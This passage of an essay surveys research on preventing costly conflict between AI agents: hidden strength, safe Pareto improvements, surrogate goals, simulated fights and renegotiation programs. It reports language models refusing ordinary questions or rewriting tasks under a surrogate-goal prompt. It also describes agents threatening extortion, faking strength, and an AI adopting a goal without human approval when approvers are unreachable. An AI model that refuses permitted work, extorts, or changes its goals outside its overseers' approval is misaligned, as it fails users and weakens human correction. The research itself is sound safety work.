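In equilibrium nobody carries out the punishment, so the theorem leaves out the harm it would do to the punisher. That harm occurs when the devices mistakenly fail to recognise each other. If this happens 30 percent of the time at q = 0.25, the agents fight more often than they would under A's low offer. They could return to ordinary bargaining after a mismatch instead of fighting, but then B could not hold A to the 0.7 or 0.3 deal and would have to offer terms that A prefers to its own low offer.

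### Would advanced agents still have secrets?

Optimists expect private information to matter less as agents become more capable, partly because agents may be able to inspect copies of each other, as Clifton suggests. Two agents that expect many disputes could also gain a lot by building a reliable test of each other's strength.

However, better technology may help deception as much as verification. An agent that can design a convincing inspection might also be able to design a convincing fake. An agent may also not know its own strength if its abilities change quickly or are untested in real conflict, and then it has nothing definite to disclose. Clifton's essay argues that capability alone may not prevent conflicts that the agents themselves find costly. It belongs to the same series as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?*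 (2022). According to the series, some conflicts may also be costly to people but not to the agents, in which case the agents would have little reason to disclose anything.

These arguments are about what agents will be able to prove, and nobody can yet test them on agents that have those abilities. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe conditional disclosure as an ideal that current AI systems cannot reach.

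Researchers also disagree about whether private information should affect the choice of remedies. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) leaves private information out. In its model, two agents can bind themselves to bargaining programs before they negotiate, and each first decides how much to learn about the other's commitments. They may still lock in incompatible demands for 50 and 70 percent of the same resource.

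More openness does not necessarily prevent this. An agent may deliberately avoid learning what its opponent has committed to, so that the opponent cannot gain by committing first. DiGiovanni expects real agents to have private information, but doubts that it would qualitatively change the most promising remedies. The main example is safe Pareto improvements, changes in how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off as before.

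This is most plausible for remedies that reduce the harm from a fight, whatever caused it. It is less convincing when the choice is between a better test of strength and a better way to make demands compatible. A reliable test that did not expose an agent's weak points could prevent every fight that A's low offer would cause, but it would not stop two agents that already know each other's strength from making incompatible commitments.

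## Can the damage be limited if bargaining fails?

If A and B are equally strong and each commits to demanding 0.55 of the block, they fight, and each expects 0.4. Their owners could keep these demands and change only what happens when the demands conflict. If the agents tossed a coin for the whole block instead of fighting, each owner would expect 0.5.

This is a *safe Pareto improvement*, because it leaves neither agent worse off, whatever their original strategies. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example in which two countries want the same desert. Each country lets a commission decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Raising an army is always the better choice, so both commissions raise one, and if both also demand the desert, the countries go to war.

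The countries can instead tell their commissions to raise no army and to treat a clash, in which both demand the desert, as if it were as bad as a war. The commissions then face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands, but a clash does no damage. Each country's instruction applies only if the other country gives a matching one, since otherwise a country that kept its army could take the desert.

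### Why the agents need not agree on a fair split

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Nobody has to estimate how likely war is or who would give way.

An agreement on a particular split does require such estimates. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or receive $5 each. Which is better for them depends on who would swerve. Similarly, if A and B each expect the other to back down, each expects a payoff of 0.55 and rejects an even split. Both can still agree to settle a clash by coin toss, because the agreement changes nothing if one of them backs down.

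But A and B must then make their demands as if a clash were still worth 0.4. If they acted on its new value of 0.5, each would do better by committing to 0.55, whatever the other did. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the real payoffs in proportion. The players first play a symbolic "token" game, whose outcome determines what they have promised to do in the real game.

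In one version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver −9. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5, and if both swerve, each gets 3. One driver also has a move that nobody would normally choose, which gives the other driver 8 and the one who makes it 0. By promising to use this move and share the proceeds, the drivers can turn every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. Each driver then gets −2 from a crash, a lone swerver gets 3, and the incentives to swerve or drive on have the same structure as before.

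Transfers between A and B could not achieve this. Every outcome except the fight already uses the whole block, so neither agent can gain there without the other losing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider. For example, A and B could promise it that they will never fight and will give it 0.2 of the block whenever their demands clash. Each would still get 0.4 after a clash, so neither would have a new reason to be stubborn. If the outsider expected a clash a quarter of the time, it would pay up to 0.05 in advance for this promise, which A and B could share. But the outsider would need to make sure that A and B did not secretly coordinate their demands after taking the payment.

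Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such an arrangement exists for nearly every game in which the players' interests are not completely opposed. In randomly generated games, their methods found safe improvements more often than earlier methods did, and the gains were larger, especially when the players could pay each other.

### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* applies the same idea to threats. The owner makes its agent care about something harmless, so that a rival can threaten that instead of something the owner values. Baumann (2017) proposed the method in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently proposed a similar one.

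Suppose A threatens to delete files worth 0.5 to B's owner unless B hands over 0.2 of the block. A would lose 0.05 by carrying out the threat, and B's agent gives in 70 percent of the time.

1. B's owner chooses a harmless substitute that would cost A about the same, such as A destroying 0.05 of its own computing time.
2. The owner trains B's agent to give in to a threat of this kind exactly as often as to a threat against the files, and proves this to A.
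3. A can now threaten to destroy its own computing time unless B hands over 0.2. It expects 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.125, the same as from threatening the files.
4. If B's agent refuses and A carries out the threat, B's owner loses nothing.

The owner's expected loss falls from 0.29 to 0.14. The remaining 0.14 is what B's agent hands over when it gives in. Baumann acknowledges that a surrogate goal does not prevent this loss or stop a malicious agent from growing stronger through extortion.

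A is indifferent between the two threats in this example, so it might still threaten the files. B's owner can break the tie by choosing a slightly cheaper substitute, or by making B care slightly more about the substitute than about the files. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda on safe Pareto improvements explains that such a margin can also compensate a threatener for the risk that the agent does not really care about the substitute.

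### Tests in language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could respond to substitute threats in this way. The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a directory listing. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours or to burn the same amount of its own money. The model advises the owner, and the researchers used 20 responses to each threat to estimate how often it recommended giving in.

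The simplest of the four methods was a prompt that explained the surrogate goal. The second was to fine-tune GPT-3.5 on examples in which it responded to a threat to burn money as it would to the ordinary threat. The third used three prompts, which had the model check for a threat to burn money, rewrite it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and then respond to the rewritten version. The fourth added fine-tuning to the rewriting step.

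Separate prompts matter because a model may be less likely to give in if its prompt shows that the threat is harmless. In the three-step method, the prompt for the decision includes only the ordinary threat.

| Method | Match between responses to substitute and ordinary threats | Effect on ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when money might burn but nobody made a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much the worst | Substantial | Just over 5%, or over 10% without written reasoning |
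| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | Best | Very small | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | Very small | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

The final column comes from 1,216 extra scenarios, which tested whether the agent would start protecting banknotes for their own sake. An agent with this side effect might waste its owner's resources campaigning against an art installation that burns money. The three-step method largely avoids the problem because it leaves the original text unchanged when it detects no threat.

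The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus perform much worse on tests of general ability, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4's scores did not fall, but it refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with various statements. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on general ability. But the three-step method often failed with GPT-3.5 because the model refused to rewrite the threat, so only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

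These results show that a language model can treat two kinds of threat alike, at least when each substitute has an obvious counterpart and the only choice is whether to give in. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that matching the responses to both kinds of threat would be harder if the target could also take countermeasures, such as answering a negative advertising campaign with a positive one. The experiments did not test whether a threatener would choose the substitute. The models tested are old, so newer ones might follow a simple prompt better.

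### Simulated conflict

Agents can also bargain as before but agree to honour the result of a simulated fight if bargaining fails. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two parties that hold a lottery for a territory instead of going to war over it. Each party's chance of winning the lottery equals its chance of winning the war. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

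Suppose B's strength is hidden and q is 0.25, so A offers 0.2 and only strong B refuses. Compared with a real fight, a simulated one would raise strong B's payoff from 0.6 to 0.7 and A's from 0.2 to 0.3. Weak B would still accept 0.2, so nobody would be worse off.

But without the cost of fighting, weak B's fallback rises from 0.2 to 0.3, so it now has a reason to reject A's old offer and take the simulation instead.

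| Arrangement at q = 0.25 | Strong B gets | Weak B gets | A gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fights | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Simulated fights, and B must bargain as before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.675 |
| Simulated fights, and B may change its replies | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

In the last row, A does worse than with real fights, even though the agents no longer waste anything. A does worse whenever q is below 1/2, so it would then accept the simulation only if something bound B to bargain as before.

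The simulation also has to use B's true strength, which is a second difficulty. If it used the strength B reported, weak B would claim to be strong, refuse 0.2 and expect 0.7 from the simulation. That would leave A with 0.3, less than the 0.5 it expects from a real fight. Binding B to its old replies would not help, because weak B's promise to accept 0.2 has no effect if B can pass as strong.

Some real fights could deter weak B from pretending to be strong, but the agents would need many of them. If A offered 0.3, the agents could simulate one-fifth of the fights that followed a refusal and fight the other four-fifths for real. Weak B would get 0.7 from a simulated fight and 0.2 from a real one, so it would expect 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.3 from pretending to be strong, no more than from accepting.

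It would be better to verify B's strength, perhaps through conditional disclosure. A mock contest on a few machines would also avoid relying on B's word. But if each agent lost 0.02 in the mock contest, a weak B's fallback would still rise to 0.28, so it would refuse an offer of 0.2 unless something bound it to accept.

Making a conflict less destructive can help even if it continues. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. One demands half of the influence, while the other demands 80 percent and threatens to trigger a doomsday device. If they fail to agree, they can fight for control without using the device.

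### When would each agent choose this?

A safe Pareto improvement makes everyone better off if all the agents adopt it, but each agent must also want to adopt it. An agent might worry that its willingness to limit a conflict will encourage others to bargain harder.

DiGiovanni and colleagues study this problem with programs that can read each other's code. Each agent submits a *renegotiation program*, which contains the agent's original bargaining strategy and a rule for improving on wasteful outcomes. If both agents submit one, the programs work out what the original strategies would do against each other. If the result is wasteful and both rules give the same improvement, the programs carry it out. Otherwise they follow the original strategies.

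DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent does at least as well, in expectation, with a renegotiation program as without one if it is certain that others will not punish it for using one. They consider this belief plausible because the program behaves exactly like the original except that it offers to renegotiate. If the agents' proposals match, the agent does at least as well as before, and if they don't, its original strategy still applies.

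The agents may still propose different improvements. After a clash, A might propose a lottery with even odds while B proposes one that gives B a 70 percent chance. If neither gives way, they fight. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*.

In DiGiovanni and colleagues' partial solution, each program proposes a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, a rule known to both agents in advance picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Under further assumptions about beliefs, both agents are willing to include enough outcomes to guarantee each of them at least its *Pareto meet minimum*, the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome.

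For example, two people want to schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second reverses those payoffs, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they choose different slots, they don't meet and both get nothing. The lowest payoff that either gets from an efficient choice is 1, so the guarantee ensures that each gets at least 1, the payoff from meeting in the third slot.

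The guarantee does not help A and B in the original contest. Their guaranteed minimum is zero, because an efficient split can give either agent nothing, and a fight is worth more than that to both. If fighting reduced each agent's payoff by 0.8 and they were evenly matched, a fight would be worth −0.3 to each. The guarantee would then raise both payoffs to zero, which is what each would get by giving up the whole block. The guarantee is therefore most useful when conflict would be worse for both sides than complete surrender.

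The fallback stops at this minimum because a more generous one could encourage B to hold out. If B would get no more from the fallback than from surrendering, it has little reason to prefer the fallback to a deal.

The Center on Long-Term Risk says that the method needs revision because a program currently offers the fallback even to opponents that have started to bargain harder, which makes the program exploitable. The fallback should probably be available only to opponents that have not done so, but nobody has yet formally confirmed that this works. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that the agents know each other's payoffs, so their theorems do not directly cover cases where an agent's strength is hidden.

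### Would the threatener choose the substitute?

A surrogate goal fails if A does not know or does not believe that B's agent cares about A's computing time, because A will then keep threatening the files. B's owner could make the agent less willing to give in to threats against the files, but this would increase the damage if A threatened them anyway.

The threatener may also be the only one who knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, including through effects on its reputation. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) examines such cases. In these cases, the owner has difficulty choosing a substitute that attracts every threat without making threats more profitable.

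Suppose some rivals would lose 0.05 by deleting B's files, while others would lose 0.6 because they have a reputation to protect. If B's agent gives in 70 percent of the time to a demand for 0.2, a rival with a reputation to protect expects 0.14 − 0.18 = −0.04 from a threat, so it makes none. If rivals would lose only 0.04 by carrying out a threat against a substitute, those without a reputation to protect would threaten the substitute instead of the files. But the other rivals would now make threats too, because they would expect to gain 0.128 by threatening the substitute. The result would be even worse if carrying out a threat against the substitute lost rivals 0.3, because the first group would keep threatening the files while the second started threatening the substitute.

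### Would agents bargain harder?

Even without private costs, agents might demand more because they expect a failed negotiation to do less harm. Proponents reply that an agent should join a scheme only if joining does not cause its counterpart to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two versions of this condition.

*Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not its counterpart joins the scheme. *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to make the same demands it would have made had it known beforehand that its counterpart would not join. Suppose A demands 0.55 because it expects a coin toss to replace any fight, but would have demanded only 0.5 had it expected B to refuse the scheme. If A still demands 0.55 after B refuses, it satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence, and the two may have a real fight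 that a demand of 0.5 would have avoided.

The Center has not settled whether the stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, is necessary. If it is, an agent may have to adopt its surrogate goal before deciding what to demand. The agent would then already dislike having threats carried out against the substitute when it chose its demands, so it would have no reason to demand more than before. Surrogate goals might also require others to verify only the change in the agent's goals, not how it would have bargained in every other situation.

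Oesterheld has raised a different objection. Even if a scheme improves on the default way of bargaining, an agent might prefer another strategy, such as refusing all threats. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly answer this by starting from any program the agent might have chosen, so their improvement does not depend on a particular default.

### Early commitments

An agent may also make a commitment that rules out these schemes before anyone has considered them. An agent that has irrevocably committed to fight after a refusal cannot later switch to a simulation. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could avoid this by letting the AI adopt one without approval when it cannot reach anyone who could give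 it.

The Center thinks advanced agents will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement, but could still rule them out by mistake. It reports that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even when given substantial background material. It therefore plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and whether explanatory material helps.

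Agents may be able to commit early and still keep their options open. DiGiovanni describes partial commitments, such as handing future negotiations to a successor with a surrogate goal before deciding what to demand. An agent could also keep its demands separate from its rule for renegotiating after a clash, so that it could commit to the demands and still adopt a better rule later.
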